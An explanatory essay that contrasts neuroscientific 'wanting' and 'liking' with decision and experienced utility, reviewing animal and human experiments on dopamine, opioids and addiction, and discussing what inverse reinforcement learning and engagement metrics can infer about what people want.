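# Wanting and Liking, Decision Utility and Experienced Utility: What an AI Would Track in Behaviour and Feeling

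## What do wanting, liking and the two kinds of utility mean?

People mostly pursue what they enjoy, but they sometimes want a thing without enjoying it, or enjoy it without wanting it. In neuroscience, Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure reaction when it arrives. In economics and psychology, Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels to the person who lives through it. Both distinctions matter for AI because some AI systems infer what people want from what they do.

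Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, illustrate the economic distinction between decision utility and experienced utility with a patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The toaster on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utility is very different.

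The economist Paul Romer suggested this imaginary patient. Anyone with a working memory would throw the left-hand toaster away, but Kahneman and colleagues argue from experiments that people with normal memories also choose things that give them a worse experience than they could have had. The amnesic fails to foresee the shock, but he feels no special attraction to the faulty toaster. Berridge studies a stranger case, in which someone feels strongly drawn to a thing without enjoying it, and possibly without even expecting to enjoy it.

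### "Wanting" and "liking"

"Liking" is the immediate hedonic reaction to a reward as a person or animal receives it. Researchers detect it in behaviour or physiology. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how a sweet taste makes a human infant lick its lips and a bitter one makes it gape, and how apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Experimenters can count these reactions in rats, which cannot report what they feel.

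"Wanting", technically called incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. A cue is a sight, sound or setting that someone associates with a reward, such as the smell outside a bakery. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, stress how suddenly a cue can act. Someone trying to give up a drug comes across a reminder of it, feels an urge that was absent a moment earlier, and relapses. Without the cue, the decision to take the drug might never have come up.

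Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts quotation marks around a word such as "wanting" when he means an objective psychological process, which may or may not be conscious, and leaves them off when he means the conscious feeling of the same name. Someone who wants to visit Lisbon, in the ordinary sense, has that goal in mind and can say so, picture the city and look up flights. "Wanting" can occur without any of this. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which cocaine users kept pressing one button more than another to get a very weak dose, while insisting that both buttons gave them only placebo. Usually "wanting" adds urgency to a desire the person already has, which is probably why everyday speech uses one word for both.

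Some scientists reject the idea of unfelt emotional processes. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, as Berridge describes his position, holds that an emotion is a subjective feeling and that a verbal report is the best evidence for one. On this view, a rat that licks its lips is merely reacting. Berridge replies that anyone may define emotion that way, but a definition cannot settle a factual question, and experiments have found people whose behaviour shifts after emotional reactions they cannot report. He adds that nobody can prove what another adult feels, so demanding proof only for animals is a double standard. The first reply seems stronger, since a person's own account is at least some evidence about a feeling, and a rat cannot give one. Either way, a licked lip or a smile is a sign of felt pleasure but could in principle occur without it.

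Dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, drives "wanting". Opioids, the brain's own counterparts of heroin, amplify "liking" when they act in certain small regions. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* calls these regions hedonic hotspots and says each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. It also calls the popular belief that dopamine produces sensory pleasure a "common brain myth". Psychiatrists now use much the same division. The 2026 review *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* separates incentive salience ("wanting") from hedonic impact ("liking"), and separates both from anticipatory pleasure, the conscious expectation that a future event will be pleasant.

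### The several meanings of utility

Kahneman's scheme treats expectation separately and divides utility into more kinds than the toaster example needs. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, explains parts of the scheme with the example of a party, and the same example can illustrate all of it. Suppose Ana receives an invitation on Monday to a party on Saturday.

| Term | Meaning | Ana's party |
|---|---|---|
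| Predicted utility | How good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel | On Monday Ana expects a very enjoyable evening |
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what the person chooses | She goes, and gives up a concert to do so |
| Instant utility | How good or bad one moment feels | At ten o'clock she is dancing and would rate the moment at +6 |
| Total utility | Instant utility added up over the length of an episode | The sum of all the moments of the evening |
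| Remembered utility | How good or bad a person judges an episode to have been afterwards | The next week she calls the party a disappointment |

An invented example shows how the last three differ. Ana rates the first hour at +2, the second at +6 and the third at +4, and then spends half an hour at −4 in a quarrel about the taxi home. The quarrel subtracts only 2 because it lasts half an hour, so the total utility of the evening is 2 + 6 + 4 − 2 = 10. An hour of mild pleasure counts for as much as half an hour of pleasure twice as strong. Kahneman and colleagues derive this adding-up rule from a set of axioms and offer it as a standard for judging episodes. They don't suggest that people do such sums in their heads.

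Ana's remembered utility may be far from 10, because the quarrel can affect how she remembers the whole evening. Kahneman liked to tell of a man who listened to a beautiful recording of a symphony that ended with a dreadful screech. The man said the noise had ruined the experience. As Read retells it, Kahneman answered that the man had already had most of the experience, and that the screech had ruined his memory of it.

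A belief about pleasure is easily confused with the pleasure of thinking about it. If the invitation cheers Ana up on Monday, her good mood that day is instant utility, while her forecast about Saturday is predicted utility. Similarly, a fond recollection is a pleasant moment in itself, distinct from remembered utility, which is a judgement of an earlier experience. Because looking back can itself be pleasant, where an episode ends is partly a matter of judgement. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of treating a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories as one episode.

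Unlike the other three concepts, decision utility carries no information about motive. Ana may go to the party because she expects to enjoy it, because the host is her boss, or because she happened to see a photograph of last year's party while she was deciding. Her choice is the same in all three cases, so an observer would infer the same decision utility. Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as one form of decision utility and "liking" as the counterpart of experienced utility.

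### How economists came to infer utility from choices

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who published his main work on the subject in 1789, understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain. He listed 14 simple kinds of pleasure and 13 of pain, from the pleasures of the senses to those of piety, and thought that all could be weighed against one another. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, writes that Bentham made the utility of an experience depend on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness.

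Bentham assumed that people's choices match what pleases them. If a man had no preference between a sum of money and some other pleasure, Bentham counted the two as equal. Read regards this trust in choices as a key difference between Bentham and Kahneman. It also helps to explain how later economists could set pleasure aside and work only with choices.

In 1844 Jules Dupuit showed how to work backwards from demand, meaning how much people buy at each price, to a measure of utility. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that economists didn't need a theory of psychology, because it made no difference to the act of choice whether pleasure, duty or fear lay behind it. Frank Taussig conceded in 1912 that people buy foolish and even harmful things, but held that a buyer's willingness to pay proves "once for all" that the article has utility for that buyer. With the work of John Hicks and Paul Samuelson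 in the 1930s and 1940s, utility became an index of preference. The purest version of this approach is revealed preference, in which an observer ranks a person's options from their choices alone. An observer who sees someone choose tea over coffee can rank tea higher for that person without assuming that they enjoy either.

Kahneman and colleagues identify two standard arguments for leaving experience out. One is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other is that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about enjoyment already choose whatever gives them the most of it. If the second argument were sound, choices would be enough even if Edgeworth's machine existed.

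They answer the argument from measurement by saying that the loudness of a noise and the warmth of a hand are private too, and psychologists measure both. Reported loudness rises with physical intensity in much the same way from person to person, and so do the reported pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the reported pain of electric shocks. This reply is good for simple sensations but less complete for a mixed experience like Ana's party, where one number has to represent several feelings at once.

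The toaster example answers the argument from rationality. To choose the best experience, a person must know beforehand what each option will feel like, and someone can choose with perfect consistency without knowing this. "People maximise their utility" then becomes a claim that evidence can refute. Kahneman and colleagues return only partway to Bentham. They apply their analysis only where a "separate value judgment" has made experience a relevant standard, and they accept that this leaves out some human outcomes. They reject one common argument against interfering with people's choices, that people generally know what is good for them, but they do not conclude that somebody should overrule the amnesic. They find better arguments against interference in the value of freedom and the danger that those with coercive power will abuse it.

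### What a machine infers from behaviour

Dupuit's inverse problem closely resembles one in artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually learns which behaviour earns the most reward over time. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. This function is easy to write for chess (one point for a win and none for a loss) but much harder to write for considerate driving. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore reversed the task. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

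The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. With inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for the weights, on travel time and tolls for instance, that make the expert's routes the best available. If a road closes, the program can use those weights to plan a route that the expert never drove. A program that only copied the expert's turns would have little guidance in that situation.

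Neuroscientists use the word "reward" for a thing such as sugar or a drug, while programmers use it for a number. That number need not correspond to any feeling.

A common form of the method assumes that people choose better options more often, though not every time. For a single choice between options A and B, the assumption is

P(A) / P(B) = exp(r_A − r_B),

where P is the probability of choosing an option and r is its reward. If someone picks A 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. In a sequence of choices, the value of an action also includes the rewards that it leads to later. Economists have their own models of sequential decisions, called dynamic discrete choice models, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the two frameworks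 arrive at the same mathematical structure. Both treat decisions as the result of maximising a hidden reward or utility.

The answer is never unique, because adding 5 to both rewards in the formula leaves every probability unchanged. More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so researchers need further assumptions to pick one.

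The amnesic uses each toaster half the time, so the ratio is 1 and the formula gives a difference in reward of zero. This is exactly right as an estimate of his decision utility, but it doesn't reflect the shock, and observing his choices at another thousand breakfasts wouldn't change that. A machine with a microphone could at least use his gasp as evidence of the shock.

Online platforms often have a simpler record called engagement, which covers clicks, time spent, return visits and other recorded use of a product. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) calls it "problematic" to equate engagement with people's true needs and desires, but acknowledges that a good measure of true preferences is hard to define because preferences shift with context and over time. Engagement also depends on factors unrelated to the user's taste. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a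 study of votes on answers to online questions, notes that the number of votes varies with how many people saw the question and when, so it compares only answers to the same question. Even with this correction for exposure, votes are still a measure of behaviour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that engagement and wellbeing can diverge, and that designers risk mistaking one for the other.

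The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the original work on inverse reinforcement learning, has said that a well-aligned AI will watch people to learn "what it is that we really want". This could mean the urge a cue triggers, a considered desire, the enjoyment that follows or how people judge the experience afterwards. Which of these can a machine infer from watching what people do or how they seem to feel?

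## How did animal experiments separate wanting from liking?

A rat that runs to a bowl of sugar water and drinks may be enjoying the sugar, or it may want it without enjoying it, and its behaviour looks the same either way. To separate "wanting" from "liking", experimenters needed a sign of pleasure that a rat would show without having to seek out a reward.

### The taste reactivity test

Researchers used the rat's face as the sign of liking. A surgeon fits a fine tube that opens inside the cheek. After the rat has recovered, a pump sends a little liquid through the tube, in one version a millilitre over a minute, so the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or work for it. Cameras film the rat through a transparent floor, and an observer who doesn't know which drug it has had counts its reactions in slow motion. Sugar makes the rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws. Quinine,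 the bitter substance in tonic water, makes it gape, shake its head and flail its forelimbs.

The same taste draws more or fewer "liking" reactions depending on whether the animal is hungry or full and on what it has learned about the taste. This suggests that the reactions are not just reflexes without pleasure, since a mere detector of sweetness would respond the same way every time. The basic circuit for the reactions lies in the brainstem, but *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) points out that higher brain regions control it.

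Recordings from single neurons support the same conclusion. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes cells in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain through which reward signals pass. These cells normally fire more to sugar than to water three times as salty as the sea. After the experimenters depleted the rats' sodium, the rats "liked" the salty water as much as the sugar, and the cells fired as vigorously to it. The water was as salty as before, so neither the rats' facial reactions nor the cells' firing simply reflected saltiness.

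A rat's eagerness to drink sugar doesn't always match its facial reactions to the taste. Berridge and Kringelbach note that when a drug suppresses dopamine, rats lick at a spout as if the sugar were weaker, yet their facial reactions to sugar stay at full strength. An experimenter who counted licks would conclude that dopamine makes sugar pleasant, but would conclude the opposite from counting tongue protrusions. Much of the case for separating "wanting" from "liking" therefore rests on treating facial reactions as the better measure of liking. One reason to do so is that a rat needs some motivation to keep licking but none to react to a liquid already in its mouth. However, the facial test works only for tastes, and for cues that lead a rat to expect a taste.

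### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had proposed that after a drug blocks dopamine, "all of life's pleasures" lose their power to arouse an animal, which explained why animals given these drugs stop working for food. Terry Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too, and expected the drugs to suppress the tongue protrusions that sugar causes. But the drugs left the tongue protrusions unchanged.

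In 1989, Berridge, Venier and Robinson used a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine, to destroy almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they never voluntarily eat, drink or pursue any other reward. They starve beside a full bowl unless someone feeds them artificially. Yet the rats in the experiment showed normal "liking" reactions to sugar solution placed in their mouths.

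In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested whether rats' reactions to sweetness still reflected "liking" after dopamine loss or had become fixed. The rats had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two forebrain regions that dopamine neurons supply. They reacted normally to sugar and quinine. Taste aversion training taught them to dislike a sweet taste, and their "liking" reactions to it turned into gapes. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes food more palatable to rats, increased their "liking" reactions as it does in healthy rats, so the reactions could still change in both directions despite the dopamine loss.

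The remaining one per cent of dopamine may have been enough for pleasure, but it was not enough to make a starving rat take a bite, so pleasure and the motivation to eat must at least need very different amounts. Wise had by then withdrawn his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

### More dopamine, same pleasure

Removing dopamine shows only whether the brain needs it for pleasure. Even if it doesn't, extra dopamine might still add pleasure.

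In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus of rats, where a weak current can make a well-fed rat eat. The current made the rats eat more, but it did not increase their "liking" reactions to sugar put directly into their mouths. Rats will also work hard to switch such currents on, as some human patients have done, and many researchers had assumed that the current must feel good or make food taste better.

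*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested the effects of lifelong extra dopamine. Neurons normally clear away released dopamine with a protein called the dopamine transporter. The mutant mice had only 10 per cent of the usual amount of this protein, which left 70 per cent more dopamine between their neurons. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with something sweet at the far end, they left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a straighter path. But they showed no more "liking" reactions to sugar in the mouth than ordinary mice did.

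They also needed fewer trials to learn the runway. Someone who thinks dopamine is a learning signal could therefore explain their speed by saying they had learned more about the sugar, without appealing to "wanting".

Michigan researchers designed an experiment to close this gap, which Berridge and colleagues summarise in their 2009 review. Rats first learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, while the other lever did nothing. On separate days, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. For a comparison group, the light and the pellets came at unrelated times. The experimenters then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the nucleus accumbens and let the rats press the levers. The rats got no sugar during these tests, and the light came on every few minutes whether or not they pressed.

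Amphetamine had no reliable effect on pressing of the sugar lever while the light was off, though it slightly increased aimless pressing of the other lever. When the light came on, pressing for sugar rose to nearly 400 per cent of its baseline, then fell back when the light went out. The light had no such effect in the comparison group. The rats got no sugar during the test, so they couldn't have learned that it was now better. If amphetamine had lastingly raised the amount of sugar they expected for a press, they should also have pressed more between lights, when the lever was still there. Instead, it amplified the cue's momentary effect on pressing.

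The same doses did not increase "liking" when other rats tasted a bittersweet mixture, which left room for reactions to shift either way. If anything, the reactions shifted slightly towards dislike.

### Where opioids increase "liking"

Some manipulations do change the animals' facial reactions, so the test is sensitive enough to detect changes in "liking". Berridge and colleagues report that a tiny injection of an opioid drug into a "hedonic hotspot" in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens doubles or triples the number of "liking" reactions to sugar. This hotspot makes up less than a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. A second hotspot, in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, responds in much the same way.

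According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the same opioid raises food intake to between two and eight times its baseline wherever in the medial shell it is injected, but it increases "liking" only in the hotspot. In one small area towards the back, a "coldspot", the drug reduces "liking" reactions to sugar while the rat still eats more than usual.

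The two hotspots also seem to depend on each other. Blocking opioid signals in one prevents an injection in the other from increasing "liking", although an injection in the nucleus accumbens still increases eating. Berridge suggests that such a small and fragile circuit may help explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

Experiments separate the two more easily in one direction, though. Researchers can raise "wanting" without changing "liking" in many ways, but opioids delivered to a hedonic hotspot raise both. The best evidence for "liking" without "wanting" still comes from dopamine-depleted rats, which are very ill.

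All of these methods also interfere drastically with the brain, and a toxin or a mutation may separate processes that ordinarily change together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a goal and produces the emotion when the animal reaches it. If so, wanting and liking should ordinarily occur together. The experiments prove that the two can separate, but not how often they do in healthy animals under ordinary conditions.

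### The salt lever and the shock rod

A more natural change of state can separate "wanting" from everything the animal has learned about a reward. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. One lever slid out of the wall just before a pump sent water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar, and the third signalled nothing. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

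After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so these rats had never been in that state. The next day the levers appeared again, without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. Until then, salt that concentrated had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever and the blank lever didn't increase, so they weren't just restless. Some days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever.

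The researchers treated other rats in matching ways and looked for Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Together, the salt lever and the sodium shortage raised Fos in several reward regions, most of all in the front half of the medial shell, and raised it more than the shortage alone did. Fos rose more than fourfold in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. This fits the idea that the cue and the bodily state act together, though Fos shows only that neurons were active, not what they were doing.

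This result doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because more than 80 per cent of the rats also made "liking" faces towards the end of the lever's appearance, before any salt had arrived. They "liked" the salty water when it came, too. But the rats had no memory of enjoying it. In the previous section's terms, decision utility jumped while remembered utility stayed the same.

The presence of a cue also seems to matter. In earlier experiments by other researchers, rats that had learned which action earned salt often failed to choose that action the first time they were short of sodium. They began choosing it only after they had tasted salt while short of sodium and found it good. A rat relying on its memory of past results has no reason to expect the salt to be pleasant. In the wild, attraction to a cue may be a more useful guide than such memories. Elephants in Kenya that have chewed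 salty rocks in a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the salt.

In *The Central Amygdala Recruits Mesocorticolimbic Circuitry for Pursuit of Reward or Pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats seek out a source of pain. They made neurons in each rat's central amygdala sensitive to light, then used a laser to activate them whenever the rat encountered a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away, but these rats repeatedly returned to it and shocked themselves. They also sought out cues associated with the shocks.

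Pairing the same stimulation with harmless, uninteresting stimuli produced no attraction, which counts against the idea that the laser simply felt good enough to be worth a shock. In a different setting, where rats learned to fear a sound, the stimulation made them more defensive. It seems to intensify whatever motivation the situation brings out, and a rod that can be approached and touched somehow brings out pursuit. Unlike the salt, the shock never became something the body needed. If a rat can "want" the shock, it can "want" something it has learned is bad and that is still bad when it arrives.

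### A formula for sudden desire

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into mathematics. Standard models of learning store a value for each cue, built up from past rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave that stored value alone and add a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the state of the body and brain at the moment the cue appears. In general form,

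incentive salience now = f(r, κ) + γV,

where r is the learned value of the reward that the cue brings to mind, V is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the state is the same as during learning, κ equals 1 and the cue has exactly its learned value. An appetite or a drug can push κ above 1, and a full stomach can push it below.

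The function f comes in two versions:

- multiplying: f = κ × r
- adding: f = r + log κ

The salt lever shows why the model needs both multiplication and addition. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the learned value of an unpleasant cue settles near −1.3. If the later term is zero and the sodium shortage raises κ to 5, multiplying gives 5 × (−1.3) = −6.5, so the rat should flee the lever faster than before. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31, so the rat should approach. Any κ above about 3.7 makes the sum positive. Each appetite has its own κ, so the one for sugar stays at 1 and the sugar lever is no more attractive than before.

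Multiplying by a negative number would also turn negative values positive, but it would reverse their order. If three salty solutions had values of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3, multiplying by −1 would make the nastiest the best. Adding the same amount to each value raises all three and keeps their order, which Zhang and colleagues think is closer to what animals do.

For rewards that are already pleasant, the multiplying version implies that amphetamine raises the value of the cue just before the reward but not of earlier cues. Suppose an early cue is followed by a late cue, and the late cue by sugar worth 1, with γ at 0.8. In the normal state the early cue is worth 0.8 and the late one 1. If amphetamine doubles κ, the late cue rises to 2, but the early cue stays at 0.8 because sugar doesn't come immediately after it. Zhang and colleagues note that their equation has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic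 discounting, which economists use to describe people who give extra weight to the present.

The model is weak as an explanation because nobody measures κ separately and then uses it to predict what the rat will do. Zhang and colleagues choose the version of the model that suits the situation, and a large enough κ will turn any aversion into attraction. The model does rule out the claim that a cue's pull must always equal its learned value, which is the claim the salt lever experiment tests.

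### Is dopamine a teaching signal?

The main rival account starts from an impressive discovery about dopamine neurons. At first they fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead. This is how a reward prediction error should behave, meaning the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In symbols,

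δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where δ is the error and each V is the value learned so far. A positive error raises the stored value of the current situation a little and a negative one lowers it, until the predictions come out right.

McClure, Daw and Montague, in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, used this signal to explain "wanting" as well. In their model, the animal uses dopamine to learn which rewards to expect, and dopamine also biases it towards actions that lead to those rewards. The incentive salience of a cue is then just its learned value. The proposal is attractive because a single well-understood quantity explains both the recordings from dopamine neurons and why animals without dopamine stop pursuing things.

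It has trouble explaining why the rats approached the salt lever before tasting the salt again. Suppose that salt now tastes as good to them as it once tasted bad, so that the lever's value should rise from −1.3 to +1.3. At the learning speed in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, each taste closes about 28 per cent of the remaining gap. The lever's value would be about −0.56 after one taste and −0.03 after two, and would turn positive only after the third.

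Defenders of the learning view can propose that the rat has a map of what leads to what and can use it to recalculate values. Such a rat knows that the lever predicts salt, but it still has to work out that salt is now good, and it has never experienced salt as good. Mike Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats must use a memory of the salty taste. They deny that a memory of its value could explain the behaviour, because the only value the rats had in memory was a bad one. That seems right, although a map that included innate knowledge, such as "salt is good when sodium is low", would also fit the behaviour and would not be very different from κ.

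A second test used the two-cue arrangement with sugar. Zhang and colleagues recorded from the ventral pallidum in rats that had received repeated large doses of amphetamine, a fresh dose before the test, or both. The treatments strengthened the neurons' response to the late cue, when the rats were also poking their noses most into the sugar dish. If the neurons carried prediction errors, the early cue should have excited them most, because it was the first sign that sugar was coming. If they carried pleasure, the sugar itself should have excited them most. The neurons lie downstream of the dopamine system, so the result shows how dopamine affects the rest of the circuit, but not what the dopamine neurons themselves compute.

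There is also evidence that animals can learn about rewards without dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice genetically engineered to be unable to make it. These mice are normally too inactive to explore a maze, but when given caffeine, they ran a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the experimenters later restored their dopamine with a drug, the mice knew which arm had the food. The dopamine-depleted rats that learned to gape at a sweet taste provide similar evidence. Both results show that some kinds of reward learning don't require dopamine, but they don't show that dopamine plays no part in normal learning.

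Berridge returned to the dispute in *Separating Desire from Prediction of Outcome Value* (2023). He grants that individuals usually want what they expect to like, and that these expectations usually come from memory. But he argues that desire can separate from every prediction of value, and he counts attraction to things that hurt among the clearest cases. The shock rod is harder for the learning account to explain than the salt lever, because the animal learns again with each touch that the rod is painful. A defender of the account would have to say that the laser itself stores a false value in memory, which is possible but abandons the idea that the value comes from the outcome.

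The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. The κ model uses values learned in the way McClure and colleagues describe, and dopamine could help the animal learn those values at one moment and amplify them at another. The evidence goes against the narrower claim that a cue's pull depends only on what the animal has learned to expect.

### Does dopamine never affect "liking"?

Two mouse studies from 2025 link dopamine to eating for pleasure, which seems at first to challenge the distinction between wanting and liking. In *Hedonic Eating Is Controlled by Dopamine Neurons That Oppose GLP-1R Satiety*, Zhu and colleagues recorded from midbrain dopamine neurons while mice ate, and found that the neurons responded more to tastier food. Raising the neurons' activity during a meal made the mice eat more of the tasty food, and lowering it made them eat less. The weight-loss drug semaglutide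 initially dampened the neurons' response. With repeated doses, both the response and the appetite for tasty food recovered, but inhibiting the neurons during eating reduced that appetite again.

Gazit Shimoni and colleagues, in *Changes in Neurotensin Signalling Drive Hedonic Devaluation in Obesity*, studied mice kept on a high-fat diet. The mice still chose fatty food over ordinary chow in their cages, but they showed less interest than other mice when rich treats were freely available. The diet had reduced neurotensin, a signalling molecule, in a pathway from the nucleus accumbens to the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. Restoring neurotensin brought back some eating for pleasure and limited weight gain.

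In both studies the main evidence of pleasure is how much a mouse eats, the kind of measure that has misled people before. Dopamine-blocking drugs make rats lick as though sugar were weaker, but their facial reactions show no drop in "liking". Opioids outside the hotspot make rats eat several times as much without increasing "liking". Dopamine neurons may also respond to how good food tastes without making it taste any better. Pleasure from one bite may excite them, and they may then make the animal want the next.

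That reading preserves the distinction but complicates its simplest version, in which "wanting" gets the animal to the food and "liking" takes over once it is there. If Zhu and colleagues are right, dopamine keeps driving the animal to eat with each mouthful. "Never" is also a strong word for a conclusion that rests mostly on rats and mice tasting sweet liquids over a few minutes. A diet that lasts for weeks could change the "liking" circuit in ways those experiments would miss. The obvious next step is to put sugar and fat directly into the mouths of Gazit Shimoni's high-fat mice and film their faces. If the mice also protrude their tongues less, and changing dopamine signalling alone reverses this, the claim that dopamine leaves "liking" untouched will need revising.

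## Does the separation hold in people?

Unlike rats, people can report whether an electric current in their brain feels good. A few patients have had electrodes in their brains and a button or dial to control the current. Their cases are among the earliest human evidence on whether "wanting" can occur without "liking".

### Patients who stimulated their own brains

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, of Tulane University, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. One patient, a young man whom he called B-19, could press a button to stimulate the septal region of his brain, close to the nucleus accumbens. He once pressed it about 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when the experimenters disconnected him. Heath wrote in 1972 that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

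Berridge and Kringelbach question whether the current gave B-19 pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying that it felt nice, and it aroused B-19 without bringing him to orgasm. They suspect that it mainly made him "want" to press the button again. Heath also had a reason to describe the current as pleasant. B-19 was gay, and Heath was using the stimulation to try to make him attracted to women, which depended on him enjoying it.

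*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The current also aroused her sexually, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, and then demanded it back.

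Her pleading suggests that she used the device more than she thought she should, but she may still have enjoyed it, and her doctors called the erotic sensation pleasurable. Neither case report includes moment-by-moment ratings or a count of facial reactions, so nobody can now tell how much either patient enjoyed the current.

### Addiction as growing "wanting"

Drug addiction provides much more evidence. The traditional explanation is that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge point out that nicotine gives little pleasure, that cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

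In 1993 they proposed the incentive-sensitization theory to explain these cases. Sensitization means that an effect of a drug grows with repeated use, the opposite of tolerance. In some people, repeated bouts of drug-taking make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the "wanting" grows while the pleasure may stay the same. The extra "wanting" comes in bursts when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress can make the bursts stronger.

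Robinson and Berridge offer the theory to explain compulsive addiction, not all drug use. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 per cent of those who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many of the rest may take drugs for pleasure, company or relief from distress, and give them up without great difficulty.

Critics have objected that addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, but their theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to liking. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. They cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years and found that those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

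A gap between taking a drug and enjoying it could have other causes. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal or distress, but they deny that this is the main problem in addiction, since people also relapse without distress. Another possible cause is habit. They retell the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's story of telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had automatically lit the cigarette when he finished the apple.

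Guthrie's lapse involved neither pleasure nor any strong urge, so habit can explain some drug-taking that looks like "wanting". But habit is a poor explanation when someone has to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a purchase, with new obstacles each day. Robinson and Berridge also cite opioid users who worked for a dose of morphine so small that they mistook it for placebo, though they didn't work for actual placebo. Like the cocaine users who pressed the button for a dose they couldn't feel, they pursued a drug without noticing any pleasure from it. Conscious enjoyment can't have been the reason, though withdrawal or habit might have contributed.

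According to a rival theory, addiction comes from too little dopamine, which dulls pleasure and leaves people seeking more of it. Some brain scans of addicted people do show weak dopamine responses. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use could have caused the deficit, and that people have learned not to expect drugs in a laboratory. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over. If craving depends this much on the setting, a laboratory scan may miss a stronger dopamine response that occurs where people expect drugs.

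### Heroin at home, cocaine outside

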